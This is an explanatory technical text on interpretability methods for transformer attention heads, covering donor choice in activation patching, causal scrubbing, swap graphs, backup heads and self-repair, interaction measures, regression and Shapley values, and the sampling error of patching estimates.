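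Separate donors for different heads can break dependencies between their outputs. Suppose three Name Mover Heads each add 2 to the logit of the name they copy. With a shared donor, they might all copy " Anna", whose logit rises by 6. With separate donors, " Anna", " Paul" and " Lisa" might each gain 2. The difference between the " Mary" and " John" logits falls by 6 in both cases, because " Mary" has lost all three contributions. But the results differ if the metric is the probability of " Mary". If the wrong names all started with a logit of 0, " Anna" would add $e^6 \approx 403$ to the softmax's denominator with a shared donor, while the three names would together add $3e^2 \approx 22$ with separate donors.

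### How many donors to draw

*Causal scrubbing* discusses how many donor inputs to draw when resampling activations that are unimportant under a hypothesis. Suppose that two such activations feed one important component and two others feed a second. The experimenter could draw one donor for all four activations, one for each pair, or one for each activation. *Causal scrubbing* treats all three choices as reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. Using more donors makes the hypothesis more specific, because it must hold under more kinds of swap. The paper's default is one donor for each important component's unimportant inputs, which means two donors in this example.

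They give two reasons for not drawing a separate donor for every activation. First, the result would depend on how the experimenter divides the model into parts, and anyone can rewrite the same model with a different division. Second, they want the model's inputs to remain "somewhat reasonable" by keeping some of the correlations from training, though they are not sure which ones matter.

The resampling procedure provably preserves the usual joint distribution of the inputs to each step of the hypothesised computation. Among all distributions that meet this condition, it produces the one with the highest entropy, so the inputs are as random as the hypothesis allows. In the example of two matching heads, a hypothesis that treats the pair as one variable keeps the pair's entropy at 1 bit, while one that treats the heads as independent raises it to 2 bits.

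One might expect broken correlations always to make a model perform worse, so that a false claim of independence would expose itself. *Causal scrubbing* describes a counterexample. In its simplest form, a model's output contains a random error $e$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and two components each contribute half of it. Normally the halves are equal and the average squared error is $\sigma^2$. If each half comes from its own donor, the halves partly cancel:

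$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e' + \tfrac{1}{2}e''\right) = \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\sigma^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2$$

The model now appears to make half its real squared error, and this can hide damage that the same experiment does elsewhere. If the two components contributed $+e$ and $-e$ instead, the real error would be zero, but separate donors would create an error with variance $2\sigma^2$. The developers concluded that a good score cannot confirm a hypothesis. They suggested also searching for additions to the hypothesis that would change the score considerably.

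Opposite changes can also cancel in the average, even when the parts are independent. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a program that adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2. The last number is +1 or −1 at random, and the hypothesis that the program ignores it is false. Resampling this number leaves it unchanged half the time, so the error stays at 2. The error falls to 0 a quarter of the time and rises to 4 another quarter of the time. The average absolute error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

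### A test on fixed sets of heads

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) compares replacement methods, including shared and separate donors. Its prompts contain 200 letters, each B or C, followed by 50 As, and ask the model to choose between the words "various" and "successful", neither of which is correct. The metric is the logit difference between the two words, and the "count effect" is its change when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. The Bs and Cs came in four orders: Bs first, Cs first, alternating, and random. In Pythia-410M, the main model, the count effect ranged from 0.24 with Bs first to 3.18 in random order.

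They chose heads separately for each order, using two scores. Removal is the share of the count effect that disappears when the heads' outputs at the last position are set to zero. Match is how closely the count effect reappears when those outputs come from prompts with the other count, with 1 being a perfect match. They ranked all 384 heads by how much their direct contribution to the metric changed with the count, tested the top 192 one at a time, and kept the best 48. From these they built a set of up to 12 by repeatedly adding the head that gave the set the best average of the two scores.

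With Bs first, one head was enough to reach a removal score of 0.91 and a match score of 0.97. With Cs first, 12 heads reached only 0.66 and 0.76. Random sets of heads from the same layers had removal scores of 0.02 to 0.07. Symbol prompts gave similar results in five other models, including GPT-2 and Qwen3-4B-Base.

The heads also mattered for ordinary language. In another task, Pythia-410M read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and answered with 77.2% accuracy whether more of them supported one state than the other. Zeroing eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. The drop was 0.8 points for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 points for heads chosen on the reports. Since both tasks end in yes or no, the shared heads may help produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence.

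To compare replacement methods, Li and colleagues kept each set of heads in Pythia-410M fixed and tried eight combinations:

| Replacement for the removal score | Replacements for the match score |
|---|---|
| Zeros | Donor mean; matched example; one donor for all heads; a separate donor for each head; Gaussian noise with the heads' joint mean and covariance |
| Mean over both counts | Donor mean; one donor for all heads |
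| One donor for all heads, from either count | One donor for all heads |

They published the lowest scores for each order, but not the scores for each combination:

| Order of letters | Lowest removal | Lowest match |
|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every method supports the conclusion that these heads influence the count effect, but the claim that a set of heads accounts for nearly all of it is less secure. When choosing heads, Li and colleagues aimed for a removal of at least 0.85 and a match of at least 0.70. No order met the removal target under every method, and only the Bs-first and alternating orders met the match target.

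These scores are weak evidence about shared and separate donors. In every order except random, all prompts with the same count are identical, so all donors supply the same activations and the five replacements for the match score are equivalent. Only the random order can distinguish them, and without separate scores for each method, we can't tell which one produced that order's minimum of 0.68.

Also, all donors for a given match test had the same number of Bs. If $z$ is the count, separate donors replaced the joint distribution $P(a,b \mid z)$ with

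$$P(a \mid z)\,P(b \mid z)$$

Two heads with separate donors could therefore receive signals from different arrangements of letters, but always with the same count. If $x$ and $y$ in the earlier example were both +1 for a high count and −1 for a low one, they would always be equal in this test. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if heads received contradictory signals about the count.

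Other changes to the experiment affected the results more than the replacement method did. When Li and colleagues took the eight heads chosen for one order and tested them on another, the match ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. When they kept the heads but measured the logit difference between random pairs of words, only 6% of 1,024 combinations of order and word pair met both targets.

### Swap graphs

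Using donors with the same count preserved the dependence that mattered because Li and colleagues had designed the task around it. Experimenters usually don't know in advance what the donors should have in common. Conjecture, an AI safety company, developed a method called input swap graphs to find out.

The experimenter patches one component, such as a head, between every pair of texts in a set and measures how much the model's predictions change. The results form a graph in which each text is a point, and two texts are strongly linked if patching between them has little effect on the predictions. A standard algorithm then divides the graph into groups of closely linked texts. What the texts in one group share, and other groups lack, may be what the component distinguishes.

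In the example of two matching heads, swapping $x$ between two texts flips the output only if $x$ is +1 in one and −1 in the other. The graphs for $x$ and $y$ therefore have two groups each. If each head gets its own donor, but only from the original text's group, both heads keep their original sign and the output stays at 1. Resampling within groups preserves the dependence that the later layer uses and lets everything else vary. Swaps between groups measure the effect of the information that distinguishes the groups.

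For a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small, the groups of Mary and John sentences matched the correct name, except for some sentences about a bone. When Conjecture swapped only the head's queries, the groups instead matched the order of the first two names. This agrees with the earlier patching results, but nobody had to guess the relevant variable beforehand. Unexpectedly, in a model with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, one head's groups matched the gender of the repeated name, which the task doesn't require. Conjecture then found a similar head in GPT-2 small.

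Activations in the same group are interchangeable for the output but may still differ in content. If a component stores $a + b$ and the program reports only whether the sum is odd or even, sums of 3 and 5 are in the same group. A swap may also preserve the output in only one direction. If the output is $a \times b$, a text with $a = 0$ can take any other text's $b$ without changing the output, but the reverse swap generally does change it. Conjecture therefore recommends comparing the model's full set of predictions. Comparing only the logit difference made the Name Mover Head's groups much less distinct.

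Conjecture tested whether the groups could guide the choice of donors by resampling many components at once, each within its own groups. It compared the groups from swap graphs with random groups and with groups of texts whose activations were numerically similar. The swap-graph groups preserved the model's behaviour better than the activation-based ones when the groups were large, and about equally well when they were small.

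Choosing donors by a shared variable can introduce information the model never had. *Causal scrubbing* illustrates this with a game in which a model can guess an unpredictable bit or decline to answer. A right guess scores 2 in easy rounds and 10 in hard ones, a wrong guess scores −1 or −20, and declining always scores 0. The model guesses in easy rounds and declines in hard ones, for an average of 0.25. To test the false hypothesis that the model knows the answer in hard rounds, the experimenter must choose donors that fit the correct answer, and half of these are easy rounds in which the model happened to guess that answer. The model's average score in hard rounds then rises from 0 to 5, and its overall average rises to about 2.6. Swap graphs avoid this particular leak because they compare the model's outputs with one another and never use the correct answers.

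The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. A set of 100 texts requires about 10,000 runs for each component, or 1.4 million for all the heads in GPT-2 small. The groups are also harder to interpret in larger models. When Conjecture examined GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, most graphs did not divide cleanly into groups, and many matched none of the eight variables it had proposed.

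Even so, the groups could be used to steer these models to some extent. Conjecture selected components whose groups matched the position, identity or gender of the repeated name, and swapped in activations that pointed to the wrong answer. In GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell from 3.8 to −2.9, so the model favored the wrong name. Two of the three larger models also favored the wrong name, though by a smaller margin. In all four models, swapping in activations from random donors at the same components shifted the answer less, so general damage cannot explain the whole result.

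## Heads that duplicate or depend on one another

A head's score is the change in the metric when an experimenter resamples only that head. The scores of several heads add up to the effect of resampling them together only if the heads don't interact. Suppose two heads determine a model's answer, and the metric is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it's wrong. The table shows how far the metric drops when the experimenter resamples one head or both.

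| How the heads combine | First head alone | Second head alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| The second cancels 70% of the first | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The interaction is the drop in the metric when both heads are tested together, minus the sum of the drops when each is tested alone. In the last row, the first head adds 1 and the second subtracts 0.7 of it, so the metric starts at 0.3. Testing one head at a time makes both look useless if either is enough, and gives each credit for the whole answer if both are needed.

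### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues noticed that most types of head in their circuit came in several copies, and wondered whether they had missed any. To check, they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching with those heads still disabled, and found other heads that now pushed the output towards the right name. They called the eight strongest the Backup Name Mover Heads.

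Before the knockout, four of the backup heads already behaved much like Name Mover Heads, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. Another favoured the first " John", and the last seemed to copy the subject of each clause.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a group's effect is missed when heads are scored separately. Removing the three Name Mover Heads changed the logit difference by 0.28, from an original 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the eleven heads' individual effects, so testing heads one at a time captured only about half of the group's effect.

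Redundancy also makes an incomplete explanation hard to detect. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough to produce a behaviour, a researcher who finds one can reproduce the behaviour perfectly and never notice the other. Wang and colleagues looked for such gaps by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two logit differences. These were similar for most choices of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets for which they were up to 3.09 apart, 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

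### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

They used 1,209 factual prompts. For each, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on 15 other prompts, then measured how much every later layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer changed. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the recovery came from later attention layers, which contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the preferred answer and now lowered it less. The compensation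 was strongest and most regular around layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct contribution that does not show up in the output:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

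Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. If resampling removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda resampled heads in several model families, on up to a million tokens of training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, meaning that the rest of the model compensated for the resampled head, but this was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, the compensation ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case resampling improved the prediction. No fixed correction factor can therefore convert a measured effect into the head's "true" contribution.

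Some of this repair doesn't involve any other component doing anything different. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final running vector by a scale $S$ that is proportional to the vector's length. A head that agrees with the rest of the vector makes it longer. Resampling that head shortens the vector, the scale falls to $S'$, and everything else counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

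Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they describe the figure as a rough indication. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of tokens under resampling and on all of them under zeroing. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeroing or keeping the scale fixed during the experiment.

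They also traced repair to neurons in the last MLP that partly cancel a head's output and stop doing so when the head's signal disappears. In Llama-7B, the most important of these neurons restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ between prompts, so it is difficult to find a fixed set to disable.

### Backups or counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that such cancellation explains self-repair in general. On their account, nothing switches on when an experimenter disables a component. Later components were already responding to its signal, and they keep responding in the same way when the signal shrinks. In the experiments described earlier, they fitted each later component's contribution to the verdict with a line, where $\lambda$ runs from +1 (an influential neuron's normal value) to −1 (its value on the opposite statement):

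$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the original signal fades, and the component is called a counterweight. Of the 68 components that followed the line, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

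A straight line is evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal drops below some level, but a head could still act as a backup in practice. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1, the head contributes 0 in the normal model, 1 when the signal is neutral and 2 when it is reversed, so testing it in the intact model would show no effect. The evidence for the line also comes from only one answer position in each task, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well.

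Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in their true-or-false task, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. But the two figures are calculated differently. Rushing and Nanda report rescaling as a share of the head's direct effect and take replacement values from unrelated text. Ahmad and colleagues report it as a share of the compensation and take the replacement value from a matched statement, and this swap does not necessarily shorten the running vector.

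*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the types of compensation in GPT-2 XL. The experiment zeroed a growing number of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. With ten heads zeroed, the total repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from changes in the surviving heads and MLPs, excluding copy-suppression heads (which lower the logits of tokens the model is already predicting). The rest came from weaker copy suppression and from rescaling. With twenty or more heads zeroed, the surviving heads and MLPs supplied at least twice as much repair as weaker copy suppression. Known copy-suppression heads therefore explain only part of the repair, although some of the other components may also be counterweights.

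The same work found repair in Pythia-410M after rounding the weights of retrieval heads to 4 bits with deliberately poor settings. The heads stayed active but worked less well. Repair can therefore occur when heads are only damaged, and choosing the donor carefully won't necessarily prevent it.

### Finding backups by removing what they back up

Gong and colleagues proved that scores from the intact model cannot always find a backup. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect of zero. They differ only after the experimenter removes the heads that the backup replaces. (Gradient-based scores have a further problem, because opposing effects can cancel in them.)

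Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every candidate head twice. Let $S$ be the set of heads that the experimenter suspects of having backups, and let $\delta z_u$ be the change in the logits when head $u$ is removed from the intact model. Let $\delta z_{u|S}$ be the change when $u$ is removed from a model that has already lost $S$. The score is the growth in the size of the change:

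$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

The function $\mathcal{E}$ is an average squared size that gives more weight to tokens the model considers likely. Gong and colleagues also proved that the change in a head's effect contains every interaction between that head and the removed set:

$$\delta z_{u|S} - \delta z_u = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}$$

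Each $I$ is the part of a group's joint effect that no smaller group explains. For one candidate and three Name Mover Heads, the sum has seven terms: three pairs, three triples and one group of four. Two measurements are enough to find their total, but positive and negative interactions can cancel out within it.

On the Mary and John task, they removed the three Name Mover Heads and ranked the other 141. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, so the method was not just detecting heads that respond to damage in general. Adding the top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

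Despite the 94.1% score, other heads ranked above some of the only eight known backups. Average precision, which falls when this happens, was 0.557. Measuring how much each head's direct push towards the right name grew did slightly better, at 97.1%, but this is close to how Wang and colleagues originally chose the backups, and it requires knowing the right and wrong answers. Conditional co-ablation needs no answer labels, but the experimenter must already have a suitable set of heads to remove.

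### Splitting a result into single effects and interactions

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define interactions for any function of several inputs. The inputs can be tokens, or the outputs of heads. For two inputs, their average interaction is the difference between drawing both from a shared donor and drawing them from separate ones:

$$K_f(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}\big[f(X,Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{separate}}\big[f(X,Y)\big]$$

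This is a generalized cumulant. If $f$ multiplies its inputs, the cumulant is their covariance. For the two heads that always match, it is 1 − 0 = 1.

The generalized Wick decomposition does the same for one particular input, $(x_0, y_0)$. It splits the output into the mean, a term for each input alone and an interaction $\omega$. Rearranging gives

$$\omega = f(x_0,y_0) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[f(x_0,Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_X\big[f(X,y_0)\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{separate}}\big[f(X,Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shared}}\big[f(X,Y)\big]$$

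For $f(x,y) = xy$, with means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, the full decomposition is

$$x_0y_0 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[XY]}_{\text{mean}} + \underbrace{(x_0-\mu_X)\,\mu_Y}_{x_0\text{ alone}} + \underbrace{\mu_X\,(y_0-\mu_Y)}_{y_0\text{ alone}} + \underbrace{(x_0-\mu_X)(y_0-\mu_Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The interaction measures whether the two values go together more than they usually do. Suppose each input is 1 or 3 equally often, so both means are 2, and in this case both inputs are 3. Their product is 9, and how it divides up depends on whether the inputs are independent.

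| Term | Inputs independent | Inputs always equal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 5 |
| $x_0$ alone | 2 | 2 |
| $y_0$ alone | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 |

If the inputs are always equal, a high value in one implies a high value in the other, so the interaction is zero. If they are independent, the combination adds 1 that neither value accounts for on its own.

In the independent case, adding single-head scores also counts the interaction twice. Resampling $x$ alone lowers the average product from 9 to 2 × 3 = 6, a drop of 3, and so does resampling $y$ alone. Resampling both lowers it to 4, a drop of 5. The separate drops sum to 6 because both include the interaction of 1.

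The complete decomposition has $2^n$ terms for $n$ inputs, so it is practical only for small groups. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs alone. In a companion post, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris recommend resampling a group of heads together and comparing the effect with the sum of the effects of resampling each head alone, which takes less computation. A difference proves that some of the heads interact but doesn't identify which ones, and equal values mean that there are no interactions or that they cancel. The three warn that researchers who don't measure interactions are assuming they are zero.

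### Regression over random subsets of heads

Another approach is to disable many random subsets of heads and find out which heads tend to make a difference. Let $z_i$ be 1 if head $i$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The experimenter records the metric $f$ for each subset and fits a linear model:

$$f(z) \approx b + \sum_i \theta_i\, z_i$$

The coefficient $\theta_i$ is the head's score. What it means when heads interact depends on how many of them the experimenter ablates. With two heads, any metric can be written as

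$$f = c + a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 + g\,z_1 z_2$$

where $g$ is the interaction between keeping one head and keeping the other. Suppose the experimenter keeps each head independently with probability $p$. With enough subsets, an ordinary least-squares fit gives the first head a coefficient equal to the average metric with the head intact minus the average metric without it:

$$\theta_1 = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_1 = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_1 = 0] = a_1 + g\,p$$

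If either head alone is enough, $f = z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2$, so $a_1 = 1$, $g = -1$ and the coefficient is $1-p$, the probability that the other head is missing, since the head matters only then. If both heads are needed, $f = z_1z_2$ and the coefficient is $p$, because the head matters only when the other one is present.

| Method | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one head, keep the other | 0 | 1 |
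| Regression, 12.5% of heads ablated | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Regression, 50% ablated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Regression, 75% ablated | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Regression, 87.5% ablated | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The heads and the metric are the same in every row. When 75% of the heads are ablated, a redundant head scores three times as high as one that needs a partner, but when heads are ablated one at a time, the redundant head scores zero. The score also shrinks as the number of redundant heads grows. If any one of $n$ heads is enough, each has a coefficient of $(1-p)^{n-1}$, where $1-p$ is the fraction of heads ablated, because it matters only when all the others are ablated. With eleven such heads and 75% ablated, the coefficient is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06.

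A linear model can fit well even when heads depend on one another. With 75% of heads ablated, the share of variance it explains ($R^2$) is 0.86 for two heads when either is enough and 0.40 when both are needed, although the interaction is the same size in both cases.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* uses subset regression to save computation. It assumes that only a few heads matter for a task and that their effects roughly add up, and it treats interactions between heads as noise. It fits the coefficients with Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to zero. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B's performance fell when the researchers zeroed five heads, for each of three ways of choosing them.

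| Selection method | Model evaluations | Maths | Coding | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five from single-head ablation | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| One at a time, with earlier choices already removed | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Regression on balanced random subsets | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

On all four tasks, choosing heads one at a time did more damage than choosing the five with the highest individual scores. The one-at-a-time method can find a backup head once the head it replaces is gone, so the difference suggests that interactions between heads matter. Regression matched the individual scores on maths and coding with a fraction of the evaluations. It did much better on swearing and worse on rhyming.

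The researchers also compared their method with ProxySPEX, which estimates interactions explicitly. Removing the heads that regression selected with 300 evaluations of the whole model lowered maths accuracy by 41.1 points, while removing those that ProxySPEX selected with 500 evaluations of just three layers lowered it by 41.9. They concluded that they didn't need to model interactions for their purpose. But ProxySPEX's developers had used 5,000 evaluations in similar experiments, so the test is weak evidence of how well it performs with its usual number. Finding five heads whose removal ruins performance on a task is also easier than measuring how much each contributes.

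### Shapley values

The Shapley value, the rule for fair division mentioned earlier in connection with attention flow, avoids having to choose $p$. Imagine starting with every head ablated and restoring them one by one in a random order. A head's Shapley value is the average amount by which the metric rises when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)\Big]$$

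Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ heads, and $f(T)$ is the metric when only the heads in $T$ are intact. Two heads can be restored in two orders. If either head alone is enough, the one restored first gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both are needed, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each head goes first in one of the two orders, so its value is one half in both cases.

The Shapley value is also the average of the regression coefficient over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1. For two heads, this average is

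$$\int_0^1 (a_1 + g\,p)\,dp = a_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g$$

so each head gets half of the interaction. The values of all heads always add up to the difference between the intact model and the fully ablated one, which neither single-head scores nor regression coefficients guarantee.

Shapley values can't distinguish two heads that duplicate each other from two that depend on each other. This matters when deciding which heads to delete, because deleting one of a pair is harmless if the other duplicates it, but not if they depend on each other. Exact values also require computing the metric for every subset of heads, about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets for GPT-2 small, so researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of subsets or orderings of the heads.

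### Information from images

*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* applied subset regression to a case where single-head tests had failed. The researchers asked ten models from four families to name the main object in a photograph, using 200 COCO images that the model had identified correctly. To stop a head from carrying information about the image to the text, they replaced its keys and values at all image tokens with averages over 100 images, then let the model recompute the attention weights.

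When researchers ablated heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference between the original and ablated models. They suspected that many heads contributed to the output and could compensate for one another. For each image, they therefore ablated 10,000 random subsets, each containing 75% of the heads, and fitted a linear model to the resulting logits. This took about 0.8 GPU hours per image.

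The linear models predicted the logits of held-out subsets well, with an average $R^2$ between 0.77 and 0.92 for the ten models. The researchers took this as evidence that the coefficients measured each head's contribution accurately. But a linear model can fit this well even when heads interact strongly, as in the two-head example, where pure redundancy gave an $R^2$ of 0.86.

The researchers tested the coefficients more directly by using them to select heads. To test faithfulness, they started with all heads ablated and restored them in order of importance until the logit recovered more than 80% of the way to its original value. To test completeness, they ablated heads from the intact model in the same order until less than 20% of the logit remained. Both tests required fewer heads when the researchers selected them by regression coefficient than when they selected them by attention weight,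 by single-head effect or at random.

Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap grew with model size. If the heads' effects were additive, the two numbers would be the same, because removing any set that supplied 80% of the effect would leave 20%. Redundancy makes completeness require more heads than faithfulness, as with the OR gate described earlier, while dependence between heads makes it require fewer, as with the AND gate. The gap is therefore good evidence that heads interact, and in particular that some are redundant, despite the close linear fit.

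The researchers also varied the share of heads they ablated, from 12.5% to 87.5%. Rankings from shares above 50% needed fewer heads to pass both tests. They say this is because ablating many heads at once reduces the interactions between them. The two-head formula suggests another explanation, which is that the interactions remain but a high share gives redundant heads more of the credit. That helps with both tests if redundancy is common, because heads that can replace one another no longer rank too low. In a model whose heads mostly depend on one another, the same setting would give them too little credit.

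To see where the information went, they kept only the most important heads and blocked image information from reaching one text token at a time. Nearly all of it went to the word "ASSISTANT" and the colon after it, just before the answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, letting the image reach only these tokens preserved 97.7% of the logit, and little went to the words of the question. To find which image tokens the information came from, they repeated the regression with random subsets of image tokens. Only some of the tokens showing the object mattered, along with a few from the background. Attention weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B had a correlation of 0.70 with the importance of image tokens.

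When information is spread across several heads, each head may carry a fragment that makes sense only together with the others, rather than a full copy. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary evidence for this in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They trained a substitute for an attention layer of an 18-layer model. Each of the substitute's 100,000 features could move between tokens along any mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. An autoencoder trained on the values of two layers together also needed only about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. If a feature travels through several heads or layers, the score of any one head measures a mixture of fragments from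 many features.

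## Estimating effects from samples and from gradients

Every effect defined so far is an average over a donor distribution, but an experimenter can run only a sample of donors. For one connection and one original input, let $\delta_i$ be the change in the metric when donor $i$ supplies the source's key and value. With $n$ independent donors, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_i - \hat{E}\big)^2$$

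The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average. For source B in the two-source head, $\delta$ is 0 or −2 equally often, so its standard deviation is 1. With 25 donors the standard error is 0.2, and halving it requires 100 donors.

Comparing two connections is easier if both use the same donors. Suppose the changes at each connection have a standard deviation of 1. With a separate set of 25 donors for each, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/25}$, or 0.28. With one shared set it is

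$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two changes. A donor that differs a lot from the original will often cause a large change at both connections, which makes $\rho$ positive. If $\rho$ is 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.13, and matching that with separate donors would take 125 for each connection. (If one head counteracts the other, $\rho$ can be negative, and sharing donors then makes the difference noisier.)

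Experimenters usually want an average over many original texts as well. With $N$ originals and $n$ donors for each, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{Nn}$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the spread of the true effect between originals and $\sigma_d$ is the spread between donors for one original. If both are 1 and there is time for 1,000 runs, one donor for each of 1,000 originals gives a standard error of 0.045, while ten donors for each of 100 originals gives 0.105. New originals are the better use of the runs.

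### Signed and absolute averages

Suppose resampling a connection raises the metric by 2 on one text and lowers it by 2 on another. The average signed effect is 0 and the average absolute effect is 2. The signed average measures whether the connection helps or hurts on balance, while the absolute average measures how much the output on a typical text depends on it. The absolute average is therefore closer to measuring how much information the connection carries.

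The absolute average depends on whether the experimenter takes the absolute value before or after averaging over donors. If donors raise or lower the metric by 1 equally often on every original, the average absolute change per donor is 1, although the effect in the causal definition is 0 for each original. Averaging over donors first gives a result that approaches 0 as the number of donors grows, but with 25 donors per original, sampling noise still produces an average of about 0.16. Adding more originals doesn't remove this bias, so this kind of average needs several donors per original.

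Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average signed effect. But when they estimate it, they take the absolute value for each text pair first, because they worry that cancellation combined with imprecise estimates could hide an important component. For the +2 and −2 connection, even a perfect estimate would come out as 2 for a contribution they define as 0. They measure cancellation across text pairs with the ratio

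$$1 - \frac{\big|\sum_j E_j\big|}{\sum_j |E_j|}$$

which is 1 for this connection and 0 if all the effects have the same sign. On 120 pairs of Mary and John sentences, they found that cancellation was frequent. They also found components that mattered only for one particular name, which any average over names makes look unimportant. (Effects at different positions can cancel too, if the experimenter adds them up.)

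### The cost of patching everything

The Mary and John sentence has 15 tokens, including a marker for the beginning of the text. Each head has 15 × 16 / 2 = 120 connections, counting those from a position to itself, so GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 17,280 in total. Testing each connection with a single donor takes 17,280 runs of the model.

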